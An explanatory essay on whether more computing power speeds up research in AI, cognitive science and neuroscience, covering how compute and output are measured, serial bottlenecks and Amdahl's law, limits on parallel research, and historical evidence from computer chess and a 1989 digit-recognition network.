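# Does more computing power make research in AI, cognitive science and neuroscience go faster?

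## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Computing power, or compute for short, is the number of calculations that a person, project or field can carry out. Research in artificial intelligence (AI) depends on it, and so does much of the research in cognitive science (the study of how minds perceive, learn and decide) and neuroscience (the study of the brain and nervous system). The supply has grown for more than half a century, and at the largest AI companies it now grows several-fold each year. This growth makes it more pressing to answer the old question of whether research goes faster when researchers have more computing power.

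The claim is roughly that researchers in one of these fields would make discoveries sooner if they had far more computing power, say ten times as much, but the same colleagues, data and instruments. They could test more ideas at once, wait less for each result, and try things that previously needed more computing power than they had. Their research productivity, meaning research output per researcher per unit of time, would therefore go up. The claim doesn't specify by how much, which matters a great deal, because ten times the computing power might bring five times the research, or 1.1 times.

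### Stronger systems and faster research

People often confuse this claim with a better-supported one, that AI systems perform better when developers give them more compute. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) measured that effect in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and found that computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement. But the same chess program plays better when it can examine more positions per second, even if nobody has learned anything new about chess or programming.

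Finding a new method is different from building a stronger system, and it can happen without unusual amounts of compute. The Transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models, dates from 2017. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that its inventors used about as much data and compute as earlier researchers had available. The example is limited evidence, because an ordinary amount of compute in 2017 would have been extraordinary in 1997. Still, it shows that finding new ideas and building stronger systems with more chips can each happen without the other.

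They are also connected, because the value of some ideas becomes clear only in a frontier-scale experiment, a test at or near the size of the largest models of its day, and few groups can pay for one. A strong enough AI system also becomes a research tool.

### What researchers use computers for

Most current AI is based on deep learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a deep-learning model as layers of simple connected units, called neurons by loose analogy with the brain, in which each connection has a strength, or weight. During training, a program shows the model examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors in its output. Researchers can seldom prove on paper that a design change will help, so they train one model with the change and one without, then compare their scores on the same problems. They repeat the comparison several times because the random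 starting weights also affect the scores, and at several model sizes because a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Nearly the whole experiment is computation, so the iteration time, from having an idea to seeing the result of testing it, depends heavily on the chips.

Cognitive scientists usually use the computer after people have done the experiment. For example, a hundred volunteers might each choose three hundred times between two slot machines whose payouts change gradually. The researcher writes down a rule by which a person might learn from wins and losses, including a number for how strongly each outcome shifts the person's expectations. The computer then finds the value of that number that makes each volunteer's choices most probable. It does the same for every rival rule, and the researcher checks which rule best predicts choices held back from the fitting.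 A laptop can do this quickly for a simple rule. It takes much more computation when the rule is a large neural network, or when no formula gives the probability of a choice and the computer has to simulate the rule thousands of times instead.

Neuroscientists use computers to simulate neurons and to process data from instruments. A simulation divides time into steps of a fraction of a millisecond and, at each step, calculates the voltage of every model neuron from the currents flowing into it, so the computation needed grows with the number of neurons and the detail of each. When an electrode picks up the mixed signals of many cells, software has to sort the brief electrical pulses by the cell that fired them. When a microscope photographs thousands of thin slices of brain, software has to line up the images and follow each cell's branches from one to the next.

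Faster chips shorten all of this work, but not the surgery, the recording session or the weeks of recruiting volunteers. When such a step must finish before the next can begin, it is a serial bottleneck, and adding resources elsewhere doesn't shorten it. That alone is a reason to expect more computing power to speed up research by different amounts in the three fields.

### How to count computing power

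The basic unit of computing is the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, and a one-exaflop machine performs a quintillion (10^18) per second. Most AI work happens on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips first designed for drawing images that do many simple operations at once. Sastry and colleagues date the start of the deep-learning era to around 2010 to 2012, when researchers began training neural networks on GPUs.

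Computing power is now often measured against the H100, a data-centre GPU from Nvidia with a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second. One chip-hour therefore provides up to 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Real workloads fall well short of the peak. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that the main phase of training reaches 15% to 35% of it, or about 0.5 to 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour.

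How the chips are used matters as much as how many there are. Training compute is used for the final training run, which produces the finished model. Research compute is used for experiments that test ideas. Most AI experiments also train models, so research compute differs from training compute in its purpose rather than in the type of calculation. Inference compute is used to run a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question.

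The claim about research speed is mainly about research compute, and companies use more of it than talk of "the cost of training a model" suggests. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6% went to final training runs. The share was 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. Some of the remainder is not strictly research compute, because it includes generating artificial training data and training models that the companies never released. The remainder also buys fewer operations per dollar than final training runs do, because chips sit idle between experiments and while people look for bugs.

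Inference, the other large use of compute, took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, as the research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Inference used to have little effect on the pace of research, but AI systems can now plan experiments themselves. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose AI experiments, included a version of the model Opus 5.0 that had to keep generating text between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens (word fragments) or received its next result. This version used its experimental compute 1.38 times as efficiently as the ordinary one, at a 53% higher total cost. The 95% confidence interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true gain could be zero. Even so, laboratories can now choose whether to use chips to run more experiments or to decide which experiments to run.

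AI systems that do AI research might train better successors, which would do the research better still. Forecasters call this loop an intelligence explosion. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists the chief executives of Meta and Anthropic among those who have described it. If experiments need compute that smarter researchers cannot replace, the loop runs more slowly.

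### How much computing power has grown

In January 1969 the Control Data Corporation delivered its first CDC 7600 supercomputer. Its label, transcribed in the Computer History Museum's catalogue entry for its *7600 supercomputer section*, gives a price of $5.1 million and a speed of 36 million operations per second. In June 2026 the Chinese supercomputer LineShine took first place in the TOP500 ranking, at 2.198 exaflops (TOP500, 2026). It was still first in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). LineShine is about 61 billion times faster than the CDC 7600, which works out at one doubling every 19 months for 57 years. The comparison is crude, because the label and the ranking do not count quite the same operations and LineShine is a much bigger machine, with nearly 14 million processor cores.

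Growth was also uneven. The economist William Nordhaus, in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, found a sharp break in the trend around the Second World War. His earlier figures, summarised in AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, put annual growth in performance below 30% in the 1960s and 1970s (doubling in more than two and a half years) and at around 80% from 1980 to 2001 (doubling in about 14 months). Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computation kept falling fast after 2000 and that the decline slowed only from the mid-2010s.

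Coyle and Hampton also give a reason for caution about the claim. Productivity growth in many countries slowed from the mid-2000s while computing kept getting cheaper, so they argue that economies are held back by a shortage of organisation and the other investments firms must make to use computing power, rather than by a shortage of computing power itself. Economists call two inputs complements when each is of little use without the other, and substitutes when one can largely replace the other. Laboratories differ from whole economies, but a laboratory with plenty of chips could also be held back if too few of its people know how to use them.

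Computing power for AI has recently grown much faster. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. OpenAI's capacity rose 17-fold in two years, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. Sastry and colleagues note that academic computing has grown far more slowly than industry's. A "large increase" is therefore routine for a few companies but still hypothetical for most cognitive scientists and neuroscientists.

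### How to measure research output

Research is harder to measure than computing power, and the choice of measure can change the answer. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, found that the annual output of AI papers and patents doubles about every ten years, while computing resources double about every two. Over a decade, computing therefore grows about 32-fold while the output of papers and patents doubles. They also built an index from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems for AI systems, using 8,858 pairings of a task with a dataset. The index doubles every two and a half to three years, a rate of ten- to sixteen-fold per decade. Some of the gap between the two measures of research arises because the index covers only recent years, when AI was probably taking a growing share of the world's computing. Neither measure is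 research productivity as defined above, because the number of researchers also grew.

Paper counts go back a long way, but they give the Transformer the same weight as a minor variation on it, and they miss whatever companies keep secret. Analysts also disagree about whether papers are an input to research or an output. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes an attempt to estimate the returns to research on language models that used the number of papers as a stand-in for the number of researchers, which is an input. Productivity is output divided by input, so paper counts are a poor basis for calculating it if they can serve as either.

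Counting citations, the references that later papers make to a given one, partly corrects for importance. But citations take years to accumulate, and fashionable topics and famous researchers attract more of them. Citation counts also rise when a field grows. If cheap computing let everyone write twice as many papers, citations would increase across the board even if nothing more were discovered.

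Benchmark scores come closer to measuring something people want, but many have a ceiling. Models already reach a perfect score on MNIST, a well-known collection of handwritten digits. Chess ratings have no ceiling, but they only rank players against one another. The worst problem is that a score can rise either because developers had a better idea or because they trained the old model for longer, and a test of the claim has to separate the two.

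Measures of algorithmic progress try to exclude improvement that comes from using more training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) defines such progress in two ways, as the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, or as the rise in capability from a given amount of training compute. Analysts don't observe improvements in methods directly, so they usually take the overall improvement in AI systems, subtract the part explained by growth in training compute, and attribute the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate technical progress, as the growth that remains after accounting for labour and capital.

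The leftover may itself depend on compute. Suppose a new method needs half the compute of the old one in small models and a tenth in large ones. If researchers invent nothing further but build larger models, measured progress still climbs from twofold to tenfold. Something like this appears to have happened. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefit grows with scale: the move from an older design, the LSTM, to Transformers, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The estimate is extrapolated from smaller experiments, and the exact multipliers are sensitive to how the LSTM scales. If it is even roughly right, a graph of algorithmic progress rising alongside compute is weak evidence that compute helped researchers come up with new ideas. *The Economics of Recursive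 Self-Improvement* adds that researchers may have developed methods that favour large models because they expected large models to come. If so, compute influenced which methods researchers worked on, whether or not it made their research faster.

None of these measures suits cognitive science or neuroscience very well, because those fields usually aim to explain something. A better measure would be the number of explanations that survive testing. For example, a theory of memory might correctly predict how new volunteers behave in a new task, or a model of a brain circuit might correctly predict what happens when an experimenter silences one type of cell. Such successes are slow to establish and hard to count. The count also depends on how severe the tests were, since an explanation that nobody has tried to disprove will survive.

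### Why simple comparisons mislead

Even with a perfect measure of output, comparing groups that have many chips with groups that have few would not show how much the chips speed up research. Suppose the AI groups with ten times the chips produce three times as many important results per researcher. Those groups are also well funded, so they have hired engineers to keep experiments running and paid for better data, and their reputation draws strong applicants and gets their papers read. Any of these could account for some or all of the threefold difference. Statisticians call this problem confounding, which occurs when a third factor, here funding, affects both the supposed cause and the supposed effect.

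Computing power also attracts researchers. Sastry and colleagues name the gap in computing power as one reason many computer science professors have gone to work in industry. A company that buys chips may therefore gain better researchers too, and anyone who simply compares it with organizations that have fewer chips would credit the chips with what those researchers would have achieved anywhere. Comparing decades has the same weakness, because the number of AI researchers has risen along with computing power.

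The most direct test would be to give extra computing power to a randomly chosen half of a group of similar researchers and compare how much each half discovers. This would be expensive and slow, so most of the evidence is less direct. The histories of the three fields and the amounts of compute used in past discoveries show which advances had to wait for faster machines. Economic models estimate the compute elasticity, which is the percentage by which research output rises when research compute rises by 1% with all else fixed. Comparisons between researchers, controlled tests and measurements from inside AI companies provide evidence closer to the level of individual experiments, but they usually measure something narrower than discovery.

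## The argument for a speed-up and the main objections

The claim that more computing power would speed up research is at least fifty years old. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) estimated that the computers of the day were about a million times less powerful than the human brain, and gave this as one reason for AI's disappointing results. In one of his estimates, the human visual system applies about 10,000 simple operations, such as detecting edges, to a million-pixel image every second. The PDP-10, a computer then common in AI laboratories, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times slower.

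Moravec thought that weak computers wasted researchers' time. In his account, researchers already knew how to solve most AI problems by brute force, working through a vast number of possibilities instead of finding a shortcut, but no machine could run those solutions. They therefore spent their time looking for methods that needed less computing, which might not exist. With more power, they could build several rival schemes, compare them by experiment and use the results to improve them. They could also program faster. Code in Lisp, a language that AI researchers favoured, was easier to write than code in the machine's own instructions, but it could need 10 to 100 times as much computing. Moravec expected the gains to compound, because better programs would help researchers write even better ones.

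John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory, replied the same month in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He called Moravec's statement about known brute-force solutions false. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could fully process one large image in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. Anyone who knew how to make a computer see by brute force could therefore have demonstrated it, slowly, on the existing machine. McCarthy doubted that the ideas of 1976 would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, but allowed that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's million-fold increase.

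The check is a good reply to the claim that researchers already had the methods, but a weaker reply to the claim about experiments. Two days per picture is fast enough to demonstrate a finished method, but a researcher still developing one might want to test each change on a thousand pictures, and each of those tests would take more than five years.

### Five routes from more hardware to faster progress

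By 2010, several AI researchers and commentators, including Moravec, had used versions of the argument to forecast when human-level AI would arrive (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010, *Implications of a software-limited singularity*). They expected processing power beyond that of the human brain to become cheap within several decades. Somebody would then probably write the software for human-level AI within about twenty years, so human-level AI would probably arrive before 2060. The second step assumes that plentiful hardware speeds up research on the software. Most AI researchers of the time suspected that software was the bottleneck, according to Salamon (2011).

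A year later Luke Muehlhauser and the same Anna Salamon nevertheless listed "more hardware" among the things that could accelerate AI. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), they granted that hardware doesn't produce machine intelligence by itself and named five ways in which it could help. They wanted to know when AI would arrive, so they counted anything that would bring the date forward. The five ways differ greatly in how relevant they are to research productivity.

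Faster hardware lets existing brute-force methods run faster. This makes the system stronger but doesn't speed up research, unless the program is a research tool, such as software that identifies which neuron produced each electrical pulse.

Abundant hardware also gives researchers a reason to develop methods that need it. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that on a weak enough computer the first version of an algorithm can perform so badly that small improvements to it aren't worth the trouble. Similarly, a $1 million innovation that makes a company 1% more efficient is well worth buying for a $1 billion company but not for a $10 million one. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* gives the example of video games, where each new generation of hardware could run the old algorithms faster, but developers often did better by writing new ones. Developing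 new methods for better hardware raises output per researcher if people would otherwise have spent their time fitting a method onto a machine too small for it. If they would have done equally good work on something else, it only changes what they work on.

More computing power would speed up research most directly through experiments. When computing is cheap, researchers can test more designs, and they can search for good parameters (the settings chosen before a program runs) instead of guessing them. They can also use genetic algorithms, which make many random variations on a program, keep the best and repeat. The computer does work that researchers would otherwise do by hand or not at all, so each researcher should produce more.

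Computing power also lets people produce and process larger datasets. In AI, larger datasets mainly lead to stronger systems, though a larger set of test problems also gives clearer experimental results. In neuroscience, processing data is a large part of the research, so more computing power may help each researcher get more findings from the same microscope.

Finally, cheap computing expands the computer industry, which draws more people into the field. A larger group of researchers can make discoveries sooner, even if none of them becomes more productive. Output per researcher may even fall if the newcomers repeat one another's work.

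### A worked example of iteration time

Suppose a researcher runs ten experiments in sequence, and each needs three days of computing and one day of thought. The project takes 40 days. On a computer ten times as fast, each experiment needs 0.3 days of computing but still one day of thought, so the project takes 13 days, about a third as long.

A further tenfold increase brings the total down only to 10.3 days, and no computer can bring it below ten, because the researcher still needs ten days to think. Computer engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law, and *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies it to scientific progress. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes *S* times as fast, the whole becomes 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*S*) times as fast. In the example, *f* is 0.75 and *S* is 10 after the first tenfold increase, so the whole becomes 3.08 times as fast. However large *S* grows,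 the speed-up stays below 1 / (1 − *f*), which here is 4. In Duraisamy's own example, speeding up 40% of the work ninetyfold makes the whole only about 1.65 times as fast.

More computing power often means more chips rather than faster ones, and how much research speeds up then depends on whether the researcher can run several experiments at once.

| Computing available | What the researcher must be able to do | Time for ten experiments |
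|---|---|---|
| One run at a time | Nothing special | 40 days |
| One run at a time, ten times faster | Nothing special | 13 days |
| Three runs at once, original speed | Start a new experiment each day without the last few results | 13 days |
| Ten runs at once, original speed | Plan all ten in one day | 4 days |

Tripling the number of chips can speed up this project as much as using a computer ten times as fast. The researcher spends a day planning each experiment and starts it right afterwards, so the last one starts on day ten and ends on day 13. If the researcher can plan all ten together, as when trying ten values of one setting, the project takes less than the ten-day limit because one day of planning is enough for all ten runs.

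Saving time is much harder when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. If every experiment has two possible results, the researcher can run the first experiment together with both possible follow-ups, covering two steps in three runs. Covering three steps takes seven runs, and covering all ten takes 1,023. With enough chips for ten runs at once, the researcher could finish the ten steps in four rounds, or 16 days, but only by planning seven experiments in one day. If each experiment takes a day to plan, the planning alone would take 22 days.

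The example also assumes that the researcher does nothing while the computer works. With enough chips, the same person could alternate between four such projects and have something to think about every day. The four projects would still need 40 days of thought, so a faster computer would bring some results sooner but would hardly raise the number of experiments per month. Yudkowsky suggests that the way equipment is used shows which resource is scarce. A laboratory that closes overnight so that its researchers can sleep is short of their thinking time, whereas astronomers schedule every minute on a large telescope because telescope time is scarce. By the same reasoning, more chips would probably speed up research if there is a long queue for them, but probably not if chips sit idle.

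### The billionfold comparison

Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of the talk with Shulman, argues that if computing power mattered so much to research, half a century of growth in it should have produced more progress than it did. Hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, so there was about 50 million times as much hardware per person. Machine intelligence had not improved nearly that much. Better hardware had brought some striking gains, for instance in chess and computer vision, but better software had often brought larger ones.

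Shulman and Sandberg concluded that serial bottlenecks hold AI back. The necessary inventions are very rare, and adding people may not bring the insights behind them any faster. Sandberg thought that 10,000 people would probably achieve less in one year than 1,000 people in ten. Researchers also have to design and build each experiment and wait for its result before moving on.

Moravec observed in 1976 that computers had improved tenfold every five years, yet AI results were still "embarrassingly sparse". He inferred that the machines were still far too weak. A long period of poor results fits that explanation as well as it fits a shortage of ideas.

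The comparison also relies on growth in the world's hardware, which is not the same as growth in the hardware AI researchers can use. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), Moravec complains that the computers in advanced AI and robotics systems had been stuck at about a million instructions per second for several decades. His *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) adds that AI performance tends to improve at the same rate that researchers get faster machines. If Moravec is right, AI researchers missed much of the billionfold increase, at least until the 1990s.

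No one knows what would have happened if hardware had not improved. Research problems may get harder as a field uses up its easy discoveries, in which case researchers would need ever more computing power to keep the same pace. Hardware could therefore have helped a lot even if the pace of research stayed steady. Yudkowsky offers a similar explanation for why science did not visibly accelerate between 1970 and 2010 despite a great increase in the number of scientists. There was also no agreed scale for "machine intelligence" in 2010, so the comparison is between measured growth in hardware and an impression of progress in AI.

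### Limits on doing research in parallel

The part of the objection about serial bottlenecks has held up better. Yudkowsky uses the term "serial causal depth" for the number of events that must happen one after another. For example, nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. Intel spent about 17% of its sales on research and development and could, with some difficulty, have doubled its research staff, but chose not to. Yudkowsky infers that the company expected its best returns from discoveries that had to wait for current ones. Shulman, commenting on a draft, noted that Intel might also have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere. Yudkowsky also suspects that adding researchers speeds up science so little largely because of how people organise it, a problem that AIs doing research might not have.

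In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) models a limit on how much research can usefully be done in parallel. Standard growth models assume that doubling the inputs to research speeds up progress by the same proportion however large those inputs already are. Trammell instead caps the useful input at the amount researchers can divide up, coordinate and recombine at the time. For example, if a laboratory has enough chips to run 20 experiments at once but only 40 experiments worth running, ten times as many chips would only double the number of useful experiments it could run at once. More chips allow more series of experiments to run in parallel, but only faster chips or better methods shorten a single series.

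Better research tools can raise the ceiling. An accurate simulator of a factory, for example, lets engineers test many changes to the factory at once. The long-run effect depends on whether such tools improve as fast as research inputs grow. Trammell, like most people who now ask about computing power and research speed, is concerned with whether AI systems that do AI research would set off an intelligence explosion. If the ceiling keeps up with the growing number of automated researchers, the usual predictions hold. If it rises faster than technology in general but more slowly than the number of researchers, progress still accelerates, but less quickly. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely.

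Trammell's mathematical objection differs somewhat from Sandberg's, because Trammell believes that a lack of research inputs has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of using them in parallel. On that view, more computing power would have sped up much past research, and the ceiling matters mainly when inputs grow extremely fast.

How much parallel work can replace sequential work depends on the kind of problem. The multi-armed bandit problem, which mathematicians have studied, is at one extreme. In it, someone repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of options with unknown average payoffs, like a row of slot machines. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) cites a proof that, when trials are run in batches, the number of batches needed for near-optimal results grows only with log log *T*, where *T* is the total number of trials. For a million trials, that is about three,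 multiplied by a constant. Tuynman and Degenne (2025) explain in *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration* that batches save the most time when each result arrives after a long delay, as in a medical trial.

At the other extreme are searches in which each result shows where to look next. *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (2018) proves that, in some of these searches, the best one-at-a-time procedure finds more targets than the best batch procedure, by a factor that grows nearly in proportion to the batch size. The proof uses a branching tree with the targets hidden along one path. Someone who checks one point at a time can use each result to choose the next point, while someone who must choose many points in advance mostly looks in the wrong places.

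Tuning a known method resembles the slot machines, while following up a new idea is often more like the tree, so extra chips should help more with tuning. This is consistent with *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), which concludes that more money speeds up large AI projects when there are several approaches to try side by side and tests give quick results, but seldom when sub-problems must be solved one after another.

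Trammell proposes measuring the ceiling by giving the same research problem and a fixed time to larger and larger groups of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out many-step tasks on their own. Several tests from 2026 come close to this design.

- In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), 20 agents working independently achieved between 60% and 94% of the gain that about 100 achieved. Agents in teams that exchanged information levelled off later. Between 10 and 20 agents, each extra one added 1.27% to the score with teams and 0.64% without.
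- In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents beat one by 21% on a programming-contest problem but brought no gain at all on research into training a small language model.
- *AutoScientists* (2026) covers a similar language-model task, with five-minute training runs on a single H100. Agents split themselves into three teams, for the model's design, its training schedule and the procedure that adjusts its weights. The paper credits the improvement to exploring these directions at once.
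- *AIRA_2* (2026) varied the number of agents from one to eight over as much as 72 hours, and its fitted formula has diminishing returns to both agents and time.

Parallel work therefore helps, but the gains can stop at a few dozen agents, and sooner if the agents don't share what they learn. Each extra agent in these tests also contributed its own thinking, so adding chips without adding agents might have helped less. The tasks were short and scored automatically, which makes them more like tuning than like most scientific research.

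Longer projects have longer serial steps. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that the training run for a leading model can take three months or more. They say the evidence is mixed on whether computing power limits progress, because it is unclear whether useful experiments must grow with the largest models. If experiments must grow, the researcher in the worked example would use ten times the computing power to run experiments ten times as large, and would still wait three days for each. However, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that better algorithms have historically made experiments more efficient, so waits could also get shorter on the same chips.

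### The Bitter Lesson and the rise of deep learning

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives an account of AI's history much closer to Moravec's. Sutton argues that researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge of a problem into their systems because this helps in the short run. As computing became cheaper, general methods based on search and learning overtook these handcrafted systems in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers had planned as though computing power were fixed, even though far more would become available in slightly more time than a typical project takes.

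If Sutton is right, scarce computing power held back the methods that eventually worked and encouraged researchers to work for years on methods that the field later discarded. With more powerful computers, they could have skipped some of that work. Moravec had made the same complaint, but Sutton could draw on forty more years of examples.

But Sutton's essay is much more about which methods win than about how quickly people find them. Sutton writes that the old approach to speech recognition lost when massive computation arrived "and a means was found to put it to good use". Somebody had to find that means, and Shulman and Sandberg argued that such inventions are rare. Sutton also describes researchers who stayed committed to handcrafted methods and disliked seeing brute force win, so it can take some time before people are willing to use new hardware. And the essay gives a handful of successes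 without counting the times people applied more computation and got little for it.

Deep learning is a better answer to the billionfold comparison. The comparison depended on the absence of a large gain in machine intelligence, but it dates from October 2010, just before neural networks began to win major AI competitions in 2012. Machine intelligence has improved radically since then, and Chan and colleagues report that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them.

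*A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, by Jeff Dean of Google, gives a reason for the delay. Around 1990 Dean wrote an undergraduate thesis on training neural networks with 64 processors instead of one, believing this would let them solve more interesting problems. Neural networks turned out to need about a million times the computing power of the day, which became available from about 2008. Before then, hardware had become several hundred thousand times more powerful with little improvement in the networks' results. Anyone judging by those results could easily have concluded that hardware was not the problem, because the benefit appeared only above a threshold that hardware had not yet reached.

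This weakens the claim that AI lacked only ideas, but it doesn't show that more computing power would have made research much faster at every point. By Dean's account, 64 times the computing power was not enough in 1990. A million-fold increase over 18 years is a tenfold increase every three years, so a group that always had ten times as much computing power as everyone else would have reached the threshold about three years early. Neural networks also needed large collections of examples and better training techniques, so a group that reached the threshold in 2005 might still have had to wait for those.

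## Evidence from AI's own history

Computer chess has one of the longest records of measured progress in AI. Chess players and programs have Elo ratings, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%. In a 2018 blog post, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy pointed out that the best programs' ratings had risen in almost a straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power grew exponentially. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) puts the rise at about 50 points a year over four decades.

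### Chess programs and chess programmers

The straight line makes sense for the finished programs. A chess program searches a branching tree of moves and replies, and Grace cites an estimate that searching one level deeper requires a computer six times as fast. In the 1970s Ken Thompson, who co-created the chess program Belle, made versions of it play each other to isolate the effect of speed. Each extra level added about 200 rating points between 1,400 and 2,000, and fewer above that. A sixfold speed-up is about 2.6 doublings, so each doubling added roughly 77 points in that range. Exponential growth in speed therefore produces a steady rise in rating at best.

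Faster computers should also have helped the programmers, who can test a change by playing many games between the new version and the old one. An improvement of 10 points raises the expected score from 50% to only 51.4%. If no game ends in a draw, the programmer needs almost 5,000 games before that difference reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck. At a minute per game, this takes one computer more than three days and a hundred computers less than an hour. In an interview quoted by Grace, Robert Houdart, who wrote the top-rated program of 2013, mentioned that fans had donated hardware for testing. But he gave more credit to open-source programs and the internet, where a programmer could find in seconds what would have taken ages to collect twenty years earlier.

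Grace estimates, from noisy data, that hardware accounts for about half of the rise in chess programs' ratings and better programming for the rest, about 25 points a year. The contribution from programming seems to have stayed fairly steady while testing became thousands of times cheaper. If the pace of chess research had depended mainly on computing power, that contribution should have accelerated. Either testing seldom limited the programmers' progress, or improvements became harder to find about as fast as testing became cheaper. The choice of measure also matters, because a steady rise in rating points can correspond to an exponential fall in the computing power needed to reach a given rating.

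Two chess matches against Garry Kasparov show how much better programming could achieve. IBM's Deep Blue beat him in 1997, when he was world champion. In 2003 Deep Junior drew a match with him using about a hundredth of the computing power, by Muehlhauser and Salamon's figures. At 25 points a year, six years of better programming would add 150 points. A hundredfold difference in computing power is 6.6 doublings, so the better programming would offset it if each doubling was worth about 23 points at that level. This is plausible, since Grace's figures for the top programs of 2008 imply between 0 and 30 points for a doubling of processor speed. But each match lasted only six games, so the results are only a rough guide to whether the two programs played at a similar level.

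IBM's hardware let Deep Blue achieve a world-class chess result about six years early. Deep Junior's programmers found far more efficient methods without a machine like Deep Blue. But their own computers had become much faster by then, and nobody knows how much progress they would have made on the ordinary machines of 1997.

### Six kinds of algorithm

Grace looked for the same split between hardware and algorithms in six fields: game playing, logical satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true), factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research (such as scheduling and production planning) and machine learning.

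| Problem | Progress | Role of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 50 Elo points a year | About half |
| Go | About one stone of handicap a year | About half |
| Logical satisfiability | 5–15% a year in recent competitions | Each competition gave all programs the same hardware |
| Factoring | Record grew by 5.5 digits a year | Unclear, though computing power grew 10,000-fold in two decades |
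| Physics simulation | Large gains in selected problems | About half |
| Mixed integer programming, a part of operations research | Some programs doubled in speed each year | None, since old and new versions ran on modern machines |
| Machine learning | Smaller and smaller gains in percentage accuracy | No overall estimate |

Overall, Grace found that gains from better algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, so hardware accounts for between half and two-thirds of the programs' total improvement. Like other measures of algorithmic progress, this split doesn't show how much the faster computers helped people discover the better algorithms.

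Algorithms have improved at very different rates, from 5–15% a year for logical satisfiability to a doubling every year for mixed integer programming. If faster computers were the main cause, the rates should have been similar wherever researchers had access to similar machines, so the nature of the problem evidently mattered a great deal. Grace also warns that people tend to report on the fields that have done well, and both the mixed integer programming and the physics examples attracted attention because of their gains. The finding that algorithms and hardware contributed about equally may therefore overstate the contribution of algorithms. The finding is also old, and AI Impacts notes that machine learning progressed faster after 2013.

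### A digit recogniser of 1989 on a laptop of 2022

An early neural network experiment shows the researcher's side more clearly, because someone has repeated it on a modern computer. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network to read handwritten digits from postal zip codes. It was a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns at every position in an image. The network had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 small images. Training took three days on a Sun workstation, and the network misread 5% of the test digits.

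In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network as closely as possible and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times as fast as the original three days. The original images no longer existed, so he used similar ones and got an error rate of 4.1%. He then added newer ideas one at a time, using the same training images and keeping the network almost the same size. The times in the table are approximate, and all but the first and last come from scaling the original three days by the number of passes through the training images.

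| Version, each building on the one above | Errors on 2,007 test digits | Training time on the 1989 workstation |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 82 | 3 days |
| Newer formula for scoring the network's answers | 87 | 3 days |
| Newer rule for adjusting the weights | 72 | 3 days |
| Random shifts of the training images by up to a pixel | 43 | 8 days |
| Dropout and a simpler type of artificial neuron | 32 | Almost 12 days |

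Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Together the changes cut errors by about 60%. The five runs would have taken about a month in 1989 and take about 15 minutes on the laptop. The month doesn't include Karpathy's unsuccessful attempts or several extra runs to check which change had caused which improvement.

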